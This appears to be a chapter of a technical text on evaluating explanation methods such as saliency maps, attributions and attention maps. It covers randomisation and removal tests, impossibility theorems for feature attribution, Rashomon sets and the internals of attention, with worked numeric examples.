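Whether a saliency map passes the randomisation test can still depend on how similarity is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports conflicting results for a model with built-in maps. The cosine similarity between the maps before and after randomisation was 0.963, which suggests failure, but their top 10% of patches overlapped by only 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance. Cosine similarity is often high for smooth maps with only positive values. For example, the two-pixel maps (1, 1.2) and (1.2, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, even though they highlight different pixels.

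Saliency maps that depend more on a model's weights don't necessarily agree better with human annotations. Cedro and Chlebus (2026) tested 11 image models in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*. Pretraining on a large image collection generally made a model's maps depend more on the learned weights, but didn't consistently make them match the areas experts had outlined.

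### Maps from different training runs

Retraining a model on the same data with a new random seed changes its weights and sometimes its saliency maps. In controlled experiments, *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) found that the seed could change a model's whole pattern of explanations. In one set-up, three seeds produced one model in each of the study's three categories (aligned, inverted and unexplainable).

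Other models are more consistent. *Explainability from Training with Applications to TCR-Epitope Prediction* (2026) found similar explanations across three seeds for each of two models that predict which targets immune cells recognise. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that individual maps can vary between seeds, but found that correlations calculated over many maps stayed much the same.

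Two models trained from different seeds can give the same answers for different reasons, so differences between their saliency maps aren't necessarily a fault in the method. To study such variation, *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) fine-tuned 200 copies of a language model, kept those with equivalent accuracy, and compared explanations only for texts that all of them labelled the same way. A hospital that retrains its X-ray classifier should not assume that last year's maps describe the new model, even if its accuracy is unchanged.

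### Small changes to the input

Maps can also change when the model stays the same and the picture looks the same, as Smilkov and colleagues found with gradients. They can even change after an adjustment that doesn't affect the output. For example, if the function is f(x) = 3x and the input is 2, the output is 6, and so is gradient times input. If a developer adds 1 to every input and changes the function to 3(x − 1) to compensate, the input becomes 3 and the output is still 6, but gradient times input is 9. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Kindermans and colleagues that found this weakness in some saliency methods. The plain gradient is 3 in both cases, and integrated gradients also give the same answer if the developer shifts the baseline by 1.

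Developers can make maps more stable by changing how they train the model. Adversarial training, which uses examples altered to cause mistakes, typically makes maps steadier when the input changes slightly. But *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) found that it can also make maps change more under disturbances that leave the prediction the same. A step that smooths the network's feature maps was added to counter this.

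A stable map may still be uninformative. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured how much tiny changes to an image could alter its integrated gradients map, with lower scores meaning greater stability. Inception scored 0.29 when trained and 0.32 with every layer randomised, so the measure barely distinguished a working classifier from a random one. They also note that people can deliberately make saliency maps misleading.

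## Testing saliency maps by removing parts of the input

Randomising a network's weights shows whether a saliency map depends on the model at all. To find out whether the highlighted pixels affect a prediction, researchers usually remove them and run the model again. Petsiuk and colleagues, who devised RISE, proposed two widely used tests of this kind, deletion and insertion.

### Deletion and insertion curves

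A deletion test blacks out the pixels with the highest saliency first and records the model's confidence in its original answer after each step. If the map ranks the pixels well, confidence falls early. The score is the area under the curve of confidence against the share of pixels removed, so a lower score is better.

| Pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
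| First map | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| Second map | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

To get the area, average the confidence at the two ends of each step, multiply by the step's width, and add up the results. For the first map this gives

0.25 × (0.7 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.1) = 0.325

The first map therefore scores as more faithful than the second.

An insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the most salient pixels first, so a larger area under the confidence curve is better. Confidences of 0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 would give an area of 0.70. Some researchers also run deletion in reverse, removing the least salient pixels first. With a good map, confidence should then stay high for as long as possible.

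Deletion tests whether the model needed the highlighted pixels, while insertion tests whether they were enough, and a map can score well on one and badly on the other. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharp maps tended to do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion. It recommends deletion because the first few altered images are still close to the original, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary black image.

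### Retraining after removal

The main objection to both tests is that a partly blacked-out image is unlike anything in the training data. The model's confidence may fall because the image is strange, even if the missing pixels didn't matter.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be. Their network correctly classified 76.68% of intact photographs from ImageNet, a collection of over a million pictures. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs still contained most of the information, but the original network couldn't use it in that form.

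Their remedy, called ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the most salient pixels, say the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images.
4. Compare their accuracy with that of networks trained after random removal.

Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods this way on three collections of photographs, training five networks for each setting. Removing the pixels chosen by gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels did. These methods also did no better than an edge detector, which ignores the network. SmoothGrad did no better either, but squaring the noisy gradients before averaging them made it far better than choosing pixels at random.

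ROAR requires training many networks, and it tests a different model from the one the map explains. For the X-ray classifier that relies on a printed marker, a correct map highlights the marker. ROAR then covers the marker on every film and trains a new classifier, which can learn to use the lesion instead. Accuracy hardly falls, so the correct map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the problem of redundant inputs. They remove pixels in several stages so that a sudden drop in accuracy might reveal the redundancy, but the test still measures what a new network can learn.

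### Filling the gaps with plausible pixels

A network retrained on images with parts removed can also learn from the shape and position of the holes. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so the hole appears on the object's side, and the network can get the answer from the hole alone.

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed that masks made from real saliency maps can reveal an image's class. They trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes using only the masks, which record where pixels are missing. It reached almost 80% accuracy with one method's masks, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

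An alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), makes it hard to detect which pixels were removed. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the software solves for all their values together.

Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods in two ways, by removing the most salient pixels first and by removing the least salient first. The two rankings were unrelated with a fixed fill colour (rank correlation −0.01), but the correlation rose to 0.61 with the new fill. Retraining made little difference to the rankings, so they dropped it, which cut the time to evaluate one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

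Neighbouring pixels may still reveal what was in a hole, particularly a small one. ROAR and ROAD also seem to favour blurry maps, a persistent bias reported in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023). In an experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing one method's maps raised its ROAR score to about the level of the two leading methods, though smoothing adds no information about the network.

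### Attention masking and adversarial pixels

In vision transformers, attention masking avoids the need for fill colours. It blocks attention to the chosen patches, so the model computes its output from the remaining ones. The method requires access to the model's internals and works only for attention-based models. These models may never have processed an incomplete set of patches in training.

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026) propose another kind of replacement in *AIM*, short for adversarial information masking. They copy the input and change the copy in ten steps, each time moving its values slightly in the direction that increases the model's error. They limit the total change to about the amount needed to reduce accuracy to chance. To "remove" a pixel, they replace it with the corresponding pixel from the altered copy.

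A random map can show whether a filling method is biased, because accuracy should be the same whether the map's most or least salient parts are removed first. On spectrograms (pictures of sound), the normalised gap between the two accuracies was 0.088 with neighbour-based filling and 0.001 with AIM. On photographs and brain scans, however, filling with zeros was also almost free of this bias.

The choice of fill could completely change how faithful a method appeared. With neighbour-based filling, plain gradients had the widest gap of any method on spectrograms, at 0.657, which made them look the most faithful. With AIM, their gap was 0.003, no better than a random map's.

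AIM changes pixels in the directions to which the model is most sensitive, so it may be biased towards maps that measure the same sensitivity. The methods that scored best on spectrograms under AIM were indeed versions of the gradient that ignore its sign. AIM also needs the model's gradients, so an outside auditor who can only query the model can't use it.

### Seven methods on breast scans

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, September 2026) shows how much these choices matter in medicine. The researchers used 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts, each labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They trained a vision transformer on 792 scans, tested saliency maps on 116 and kept the rest for validation.

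The comparison covered seven methods. Grad-CAM, HiResCAM, Grad-SAM, GMAR and gradient attention rollout explain a chosen class, and the last three combine gradients with attention weights. Last-layer attention and attention rollout use only attention weights, so for a given input they produce the same map for every class.

The researchers removed patches in four ways. Three replaced each patch with a fixed value: "black" and "white", which were both far outside the range of any test scan, or the lowest value in the scan itself. The fourth was attention masking. These are the deletion scores for the class-specific methods, where lower is better.

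| Map | Black | White | Scan's lowest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 or 0.445 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

The study gives two different figures for GMAR under attention masking, but both place it well behind the leaders.

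With black masking, random removal scored 0.355 and the methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358. Someone who ran only this test would conclude that none of the maps was much better than chance. With attention masking, the gap between a random map and the best two was 0.176. Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled choice, but filling the removed parts with the scan's lowest value gave nearly as wide a gap, 0.153. Much of the problem with black masking may therefore be that it uses an impossible brightness.

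Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout did best with all four replacements, which is better evidence for them than any single score. It is uncertain which of the two is better. Under attention masking, they tied on deletion, Grad-CAM was slightly ahead on insertion (0.637 to 0.621), and gradient attention rollout was slightly ahead when the researchers counted only the first 30% of removals. The confidence intervals overlapped in all three comparisons.

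Class-specific methods have an advantage in these tests because the score tracks confidence in one class. To make the comparison with attention-only maps fairer, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each method's maps over all three classes, ignoring the sign of the gradients. Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random map's 0.512, and gradient attention rollout's rose to 0.409. Last-layer attention scored 0.407 and attention rollout 0.413. Much of the class-specific methods' original lead therefore came from using maps made for the class being scored, although averaging may also have damaged maps that were not designed to be averaged.

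The study covers one task and one model, a classifier that was right only 57% of the time on the three classes. A map can still be faithful to a poor model, but a more accurate model might use different evidence and respond differently to missing patches, so the methods may rank differently when tested on it.

### Overlap with a tumour

Many studies score a medical saliency map by its overlap with an outline drawn by experts, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. An October 2026 paper by Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues makes this distinction in its title, *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*.

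Two networks were trained to distinguish three types of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. One had ordinary training, while the other was also trained to produce consistent Grad-CAM maps when an image was flipped or cropped, without being given the tumour outlines.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Map's peak inside the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
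| Share of saliency inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal by region (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Overlap with the tumour improved on both measures, but the three removal tests gave conflicting results about faithfulness. The comparison is also between two different networks, so part of the change in the removal scores may come from how each network responds to damaged images. Akter and colleagues used one random seed and present the results as a case study.

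Earlier research on this dataset found that a model could predict the tumour type from information outside the tumour, such as which slice of the brain someone had selected, so the tumour's outline can't serve as the correct answer for a saliency map. For pituitary tumours, both networks in the new study were over 94% accurate, but the map's peak fell inside the tumour less than 13% of the time. The maps may be poor, or the networks may use the surroundings, and measuring overlap can't distinguish the two.

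In a November 2026 paper, *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues report a similar split between methods applied to one network. Their variant of Grad-CAM peaked inside the tumour in 43.3% of brain scans, compared with 19.9% for Grad-CAM. It had the best insertion score of the methods they tested but a worse deletion score than Grad-CAM (0.510 against 0.465). They attribute this to the test, because following their map removes scattered pixels, which damages the image less than removing a solid block would. That is plausible, but one could use the same argument to excuse almost any detailed map that did badly on deletion.

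The same study shows more clearly why overlap with the tumour can mislead. LayerCAM, an older method, came second to this variant, with its peak inside the tumour in 30.7% of scans. But after the researchers randomised the network's final classification layer, LayerCAM's maps still had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the originals, so it was finding tumours largely independently of what the classifier had learned about them.

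### Data with a known answer

Since nobody knows the correct saliency map for an ordinary classifier, some researchers construct data where they do know it. Hooker and colleagues generated examples with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the label, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative features first. When they removed those features without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. Accuracy held until all 12 were gone when they did retrain it, which showed that the ranking was bad.

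However, the known answer in this experiment is which features carry information about the label, not which ones the model uses. The formula that generated the features added the same random noise to all 16, at different strengths. Suppose one feature is signal plus noise and another is the noise alone. The second can't predict the label on its own, but a model can subtract it from the first to recover the signal. The least-squares model in the experiment would use the uninformative features this way, so removing them would harm it. The early fall in accuracy therefore partly reflected the original model's reliance on those features.

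Known answers are harder to construct for images. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020) describe an early attempt using pictures generated by rules, like those in tests of human visual reasoning. They could work out the correct maps only for very simple models, and the results poorly predicted what happened with more complex ones. Yona and Greenfeld's paired photographs provide a coarser answer, since only one photograph in each pair determined the label. Such a test can detect a map that highlights the wrong photograph, but it can't check how the map distributes importance within the right one.

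### An audit of factory inspection models

In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (May 2026), Jia, Zhao and Li tested the theory that a method produces more faithful maps if it reads the operations that a model uses to make its decision. They therefore expected attention rollout, which reads the attention weights, to do better on a vision transformer than Grad-CAM, which has to reconstruct importance from gradients.

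In one study, researchers trained four networks, each with three random seeds, on about 173,000 wafer maps, which show the working and defective chips on a silicon disc. When they replaced the most salient pixels with zeros, the vision transformer with attention rollout had a deletion score of 0.211, while the other three networks, with Grad-CAM, scored between 0.432 and 0.525. Differences between the networks might have explained the gap, so the researchers also applied RISE to all four. All four then scored between 0.091 and 0.130, which suggests that the gap came mainly from the explanation methods.

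But the theory didn't hold when Jia and colleagues blurred the most salient pixels instead of setting them to zero. The vision transformer's score rose to 0.693, and a convolutional network with Grad-CAM had the best score, 0.559. They argue that zero is the natural choice because it already represents the background of a wafer map, while blurring can leave traces of a small defect. This is a reasonable defence of the test for wafers, but the result holds only for that combination of model, method and fill.

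RISE did well on the wafers, perhaps partly because it makes its maps by setting pixels to zero, as the test does. On photographs of manufactured objects, it did worse than Grad-CAM on all three networks that used Grad-CAM. The vision transformer's attention rollout maps had the best overlap with the real defects in these photographs but the worst deletion score of the four standard pairings.

### When the tests disagree

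Tomsett and colleagues had already found such reversals in 2020. They scored four saliency methods and an edge detector on 10,000 small photographs with one network. When they removed the most salient pixels first and replaced them with the average colour, gradient times input ranked highest. When they used random colours instead, a version of SHAP ranked highest. When they removed the least salient pixels first, the edge detector was among the best and gradient times input ranked last.

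They suggest that this happens partly because an edge detector gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and replacing those areas removes little that the network needs. Painting over the edges with an average colour doesn't hide them, because a line of a different shade remains in the same place. The test scores therefore depend on how the fill interacts with edges as well as on the map.

Later methods of filling in the removed parts have reduced the disagreement but not ended it. Hsieh and colleagues ranked saliency methods on ImageNet using both orders of removal. When the removed parts were replaced with zeros, the two rankings were negatively correlated for all three networks, with a correlation as low as −0.62. The correlation was between 0.76 and 0.82 with neighbour-based filling and between 0.49 and 0.61 with AIM. Across images, sound and brain signals, however, AIM gave the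 most consistent rankings in 30 of 48 settings. Hsieh and colleagues caution that consistent rankings aren't necessarily accurate, because a fill that leaves the same clues behind in both tests can make them agree.

Most studies report averages over many images, but a radiologist looks at one map at a time. Tomsett and colleagues therefore measured whether a test ranked the methods in the same order on each image, using a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, but no version of the tests scored above 0.48. Without the edge detector, which was easy to rank, the highest value was 0.37. The method with the best average score could easily produce one of the worst maps for a particular scan.

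## Proofs about what attributions cannot tell

People often use an attribution to predict what would happen if an input changed. A loan applicant might see a positive attribution for income and conclude that earning more would raise the score. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that such conclusions can be no better than guesses, however accurately the software computes the attributions. They cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results.

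### Three models with the same attribution

Suppose a model f has a single input z, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the change in output from the baseline, so the attribution to z has to be f(1) − f(0).

| Model | f(0) | f(1) | Attribution | Slope at z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = z | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 (rising) |
| f = 4z up to z = 0.5, then 3 − 2z | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 (falling) |
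| f = min(1, 2z) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 (flat) |

A person who wants a higher output would raise z in the first model and lower it slightly in the second. In the third, small changes to z have no effect. The attribution is 1 in all three cases because it depends only on the output at the two endpoints. The second model's output rises to 2 and then falls, but completeness constrains only the net change.

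Models that behave identically near the input can also get different attributions. If f = z above 0.5 but f = 3 − 5z below it, the model matches the first model around z = 1, yet its attribution is 1 − 3 = −2. An attribution of 0 doesn't mean the input is irrelevant. If f = 2z up to 0.5 and 2 − 2z after that, the attribution is 0 because the output is 0 at both endpoints, but the slope at z = 1 is −2.

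All these attributions correctly measure how far the output is from its value at the baseline, but it is a mistake to use them to infer how small changes would affect the output.

### The theorem

The general result covers any attribution method with two properties. The first is completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline, or its average output if the baseline is a distribution of inputs. The second is linearity, which means that if a model is a sum of functions of single inputs, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, each input must get the same attribution as if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

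The user wants to know which of two behaviours a model has near x, such as "the output rises with income" or "the output falls with income". A test looks only at the attribution and decides whether to reject the first behaviour in favour of the second. Bilodeau and colleagues measure its quality in two ways:

- Specificity is the probability that the test correctly keeps the first behaviour, for whichever model with that behaviour makes this probability lowest.
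- Sensitivity is the probability that the test correctly switches to the second behaviour, again for the least favourable model.

These are worst cases over models, unlike the sensitivity of the sepsis model, which was a share of patients. The theorem is

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5. A test that always rejects the first behaviour has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. No test based on a complete and linear attribution can improve on this trade-off.

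The proof needs two assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously over an interval around its current value, and some of the baseline lies outside the interval the user is asking about. In the three-model example, the user might ask about z between 0.6 and 1.4, while the baseline is 0. Second, the class of possible models must include models that follow either behaviour inside the interval and consist of straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this assumption. Linear models don't, because their slope is the same everywhere, and for them the attribution does reveal the local behaviour.

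The proof uses models that respond to only one input. Linearity lets us ignore the other inputs, and completeness then makes the attribution equal to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline. We can give that average any value by changing the function outside the interval around x, which leaves its behaviour near x unchanged. So a model that rises near x and one that falls near x can have the same attribution. Any test based on the attribution must then reject the hypothesis that the model is rising with the same probability p for both. Its specificity is therefore at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p, so the two can't add up to more than 1.

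### Eight datasets

Training might produce only well-behaved networks, for which attributions work better than the theorem guarantees. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this possibility on five tabular datasets, including credit approvals and the ages of shellfish, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks per dataset from different random seeds and computed attributions for 20 test examples.

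For each example, they changed one feature at a time, by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded the true effect on the output. They then asked two questions. The recourse question was whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output. The spurious-feature question was whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, meaning it varied more than in 80% of comparison cases.

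SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets but failed on others. The researchers suspect that networks trained on tabular data can be quite simple, so the local slope is a good guide to how the output responds to a moderate change in a feature. For integrated gradients, a baseline of zeros generally did worse than one that set every feature to its minimum, but nobody could have known that in advance.

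On images, every method performed near chance. This counts less against the methods because the researchers treated each pixel as a separate feature and tested ten pixels at a time. Their SHAP software also hid groups of pixels, although the question was about single ones. People usually read a saliency map by region, and a map that can't predict the effect of one pixel could still locate an influential patch.

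### Does the worst case matter?

The theorem concerns the least favourable model, which an ordinary trained network may not resemble. The experiments address this concern best, but Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate an average over a very simple family of curves, f = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. For certain baselines, the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign for between 25% and 50% of the curves. For instance, the curve x² − x is rising at x = 1, where its output is 0. If the baseline inputs average 0 and their squares average 0.6, the average output is 0.6, so the attribution is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6.

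The reply is stronger when the developer knows something about the model. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) consider every model that the user thinks possible and that gives the observed prediction. They call an explanation informative if it can rule out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs. This is a weak requirement, since ruling out a few patterns in a tiny region is enough. SHAP still fails it for decision trees of unlimited depth, but meets it when the trees have a fixed maximum depth. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, so a fact about one part of it limits what the rest can do. But many commercial models add up hundreds of small trees, and the sum can behave like one very deep tree.

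Their definition is demanding in that it concerns predictions at other inputs. SHAP fails even for sums of one-input functions if those functions are trees of unlimited depth. For such models, SHAP correctly measures how much each input contributed compared with its average contribution, but a user can't conclude anything from this about the prediction for an applicant with a slightly different income.

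### Gradients and very small changes

Gradients distinguish the three models in the table, with values of 1, −2 and 0. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that a gradient reliably shows whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change. How small the change must be depends on the model and can't be determined from the gradient alone.

The function f = z + 0.001 × sin(10,000z) never differs from z by more than 0.001, so its graph looks like a straight line. But the sine term adds ripples so narrow that the gradient swings between −9 and 11. Günther and colleagues prove that if a model may have such ripples, one can infer nothing about its predictions at other points from its gradient at one point. The gradient becomes informative if there is a limit on how fast it can change. For example, if the slope is 2 and can change by at most 4 per unit of input, it must stay positive within half a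 unit in either direction.

Developers can sometimes enforce such limits during training. A user who receives a gradient map without any information about these limits cannot know how far to trust it.

### Asking the model directly

An auditor can test one specific change, such as lowering the loan applicant's debts, by running the model once more. Showing that no change within a certain range would matter takes more runs.

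Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a simple procedure that tries random values within the range and reports a dependence if any of them changes the output. The procedure needs a limit on how steep the model can be, because otherwise every query could miss a narrow spike. Suppose the output can change by at most 1 per unit of input, the auditor varies a feature by up to 0.05, and a change of 0.01 in the output would matter. A spike that high must cover at least a fifth of the range, even if its peak is at the edge, so eleven random queries would find it more than 90% of the time.

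The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the paper gives roughly 20,000 runs for the same limits and a detection rate of over 90%. This assumes that the spike lies away from the edges of the range. A spike in a corner can be half as wide in every direction, which multiplies the number of runs by 2¹⁰, to more than 20 million. The researchers also prove that no procedure that only queries outputs and gradients can avoid exponential growth for every model of this kind.

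Real models may be much easier to test than the worst case. An auditor can also ask a narrower question, such as whether the X-ray classifier changes its answer when someone paints over the marker. A few runs per film would answer that, without testing every possible alteration of the marker.

### The set of equally good models

So far the difficulty has been that different behaviours can produce the same attribution. A second difficulty arises when models that predict equally well have different attributions. Statisticians call a collection of such models a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines it as every model in a class whose expected loss (average error) is within a small margin ε of a reference model's:

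R(ε) = {f : loss(f) ≤ loss(reference) + ε}

Such sets are large when features are strongly correlated (collinear). Suppose an outcome equals 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, and the two features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.98. One model predicts 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and another predicts 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. Each has an average squared error of 0.0064, while the outcome's variance is 0.99. Their predictions are nearly the same, but the first model relies mainly on x₁ and the second mainly on x₂.

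### Why no single ranking suits all of them

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (May 2026) used such disagreements to prove the main result of *The Attribution Impossibility*. They define three desirable properties for rankings of features by importance, which is usually measured as the average size of a feature's SHAP values over a dataset.

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
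- It is stable if it stays the same for every model in the class.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order. This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the change in output.

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two models put a pair of features in opposite orders. A complete ranking must place either x₁ above x₂ or x₂ above x₁. Suppose it places x₁ first. If it is stable, it does so for both models in the example above. But the second model relies more on x₂, so the ranking isn't faithful to that model. If the ranking places x₂ first, it isn't faithful to the first model.

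This argument follows almost directly from the definitions, and it would also apply to two models of very different quality. Caraker and colleagues use symmetry to prove the more substantial result that equally good models can have different attributions. If two features play the same role in the data, swapping them inside a model swaps their attributions but leaves the model's expected error unchanged. So for every model in which one feature has the larger attribution, there is an equally accurate model in which the other does.

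Real features are rarely perfectly symmetric, so the researchers measured how often rankings changed in practice. They trained 50 boosted-tree models, each a sum of many small decision trees, on 30 measurements of breast tumours. Two measurements called worst perimeter and worst area had a correlation of 0.98, and pairs of models disagreed 48% of the time about which mattered more. For another two measurements, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, pairs of models disagreed 2% of the time, so correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable.

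Of the feature pairs, 37% were unstable, meaning they changed order in more than 10% of comparisons. Some of this instability came from testing each model on different patients, since the share fell to 23% when the test patients stayed the same. For neural networks, the share was 87%. Random sampling in the SHAP software could explain only a small part of that, because repeating the calculation on one fixed network made just 11% of pairs unstable.

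Whether instability is a defect depends on what the ranking is for. A hospital investigating its own classifier needs an explanation that is faithful to that classifier, even if retraining would change the explanation. A biologist who wants to know which measurements matter for tumours in general has no reason to prefer one random seed over another, so a ranking that changes with the seed is a poor guide.

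### What averaging gains and gives up

Caraker and colleagues recommend training many models, typically 25, and averaging their attributions. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of models, so with enough models a real difference in importance exceeds the noise. On simulated data, averaging over 25 models cut disagreements between correlated features from 16–19% to 3–4%.

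Averaging attributions across models leaves equally important features tied, because their averages approach the same value. In any finite group of models the averages will still differ slightly, so sorting them would produce another arbitrary order. The researchers therefore compare the average difference between two features with its standard error. If 25 models give an average difference of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is 0.1 / √25 = 0.02. The ratio is 1, below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the analyst should report a tie.

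Close pairs can require many more models. For worst perimeter and worst area, averages over 25 models still disagreed 29.8% of the time. The reported rate of zero with 50 models is probably an artefact, since only 50 models were available to draw from. By the researchers' own formula, reducing the rate to 5% would take about 120 models. Training that many is easy for boosted trees but unrealistic for a large language model.

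The average also no longer describes any particular model. Caraker and colleagues suggest that a lender could avoid giving applicants arbitrary reasons by averaging over 25 models and naming income and debt-to-income ratio jointly. This seems doubtful as an explanation of a refusal, because the lender scored the applicant with one model, which may have relied almost entirely on income. US rules require the stated reasons to describe accurately what the lender scored.

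Averaging attributions over a few models can also make one feature look more important than another when the two matter equally. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) generated data from a formula in which x₁ and x₂ played identical roles, and trained five networks that all predicted well. At a point where the two features had equal values, the average attribution was 3.90 for x₁ and 4.65 for x₂. Four of the networks ranked the features in that order, but the second most accurate network ranked them the other way.

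Laberge and colleagues propose reporting only the comparisons on which every model in the Rashomon set agrees. In this example, x₁ and x₂ ranked above the other two features in all five networks, so an analyst could report that and leave x₁ and x₂ unordered. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) also calculates a feature's importance for every model in the set.

Finding every good model is impractical for most model classes, and five networks are only a small sample. Laberge and colleagues developed methods to check whether all the good models agree for additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests, but not for neural networks. Analysts also have to decide how much error to allow. Admitting less accurate models can only remove comparisons from the list, and may eventually remove all of them.

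## What an attention map shows and leaves out

An attention map shows weights from an intermediate step in the model's calculation, and later steps can make a heavily weighted token almost irrelevant to the prediction. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain predictions, and much of the argument depends on these later steps.

### One head, step by step

The transformer comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. Their formula for one attention head is

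Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

At every position, the head multiplies the latent state by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. Q, K and V are tables of these lists, with one row per position, and d is the length of a key. To update one position, the head takes four steps:

1. Multiply the position's query by each key, number by number, and add up the products. This gives one raw score per key.
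2. Divide the scores by √d, because long keys tend to produce large scores, which leave softmax with tiny gradients and may slow training.
3. Apply softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. Multiply each value by its weight and add up the results.

Suppose each key has four numbers, and the raw scores for two tokens are 2.78 and 0. Dividing by 2 gives 1.39 and 0, and softmax turns these into weights of 0.8 and 0.2. An attention map is a heatmap of such weights, with a row for each position the head updates and a column for each position it draws on. The first token's cell is four times as bright as the second's.

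The map stops at the third step. After the fourth, the model multiplies the sum by another learned matrix. This has the same effect as multiplying each value by that matrix before summing, which gives the projected values. Suppose the projected values are single numbers, 0.1 for the first token and 2 for the second. The output is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.48. The first token has 80% of the attention but contributes only 0.08 of the output, or 17%.

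If the first token's projected value is −0.1 instead, the heatmap stays the same, but the output becomes −0.08 + 0.4 = 0.32. The first token lowers the output, so its share is −0.08 / 0.32 = −25%, and the second token's share is 125%.

### The rest of the layer

The original transformer ran eight heads in each attention layer and combined their outputs. If one head contributes 0.48 at a position and another contributes −0.48, the two cancel, but neither heatmap shows this.

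The model then adds the combined output to the state already at that position, a shortcut called the residual path. Adding 0.48 barely changes a state of 10 but would dominate a state of 0.1. A feed-forward layer, which is a small network, then processes each position separately. If one of its units subtracted 0.5 from its input and set negative results to zero, it would give 0 whether attention had delivered 0.48 or nothing.

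The columns of the map can also mislead. In the first layer, the column labelled "cat" refers to that word and its place in the sentence. By the fourth layer, the state at that position also contains information from many other words, so a bright cell in the column may reflect information from those words.

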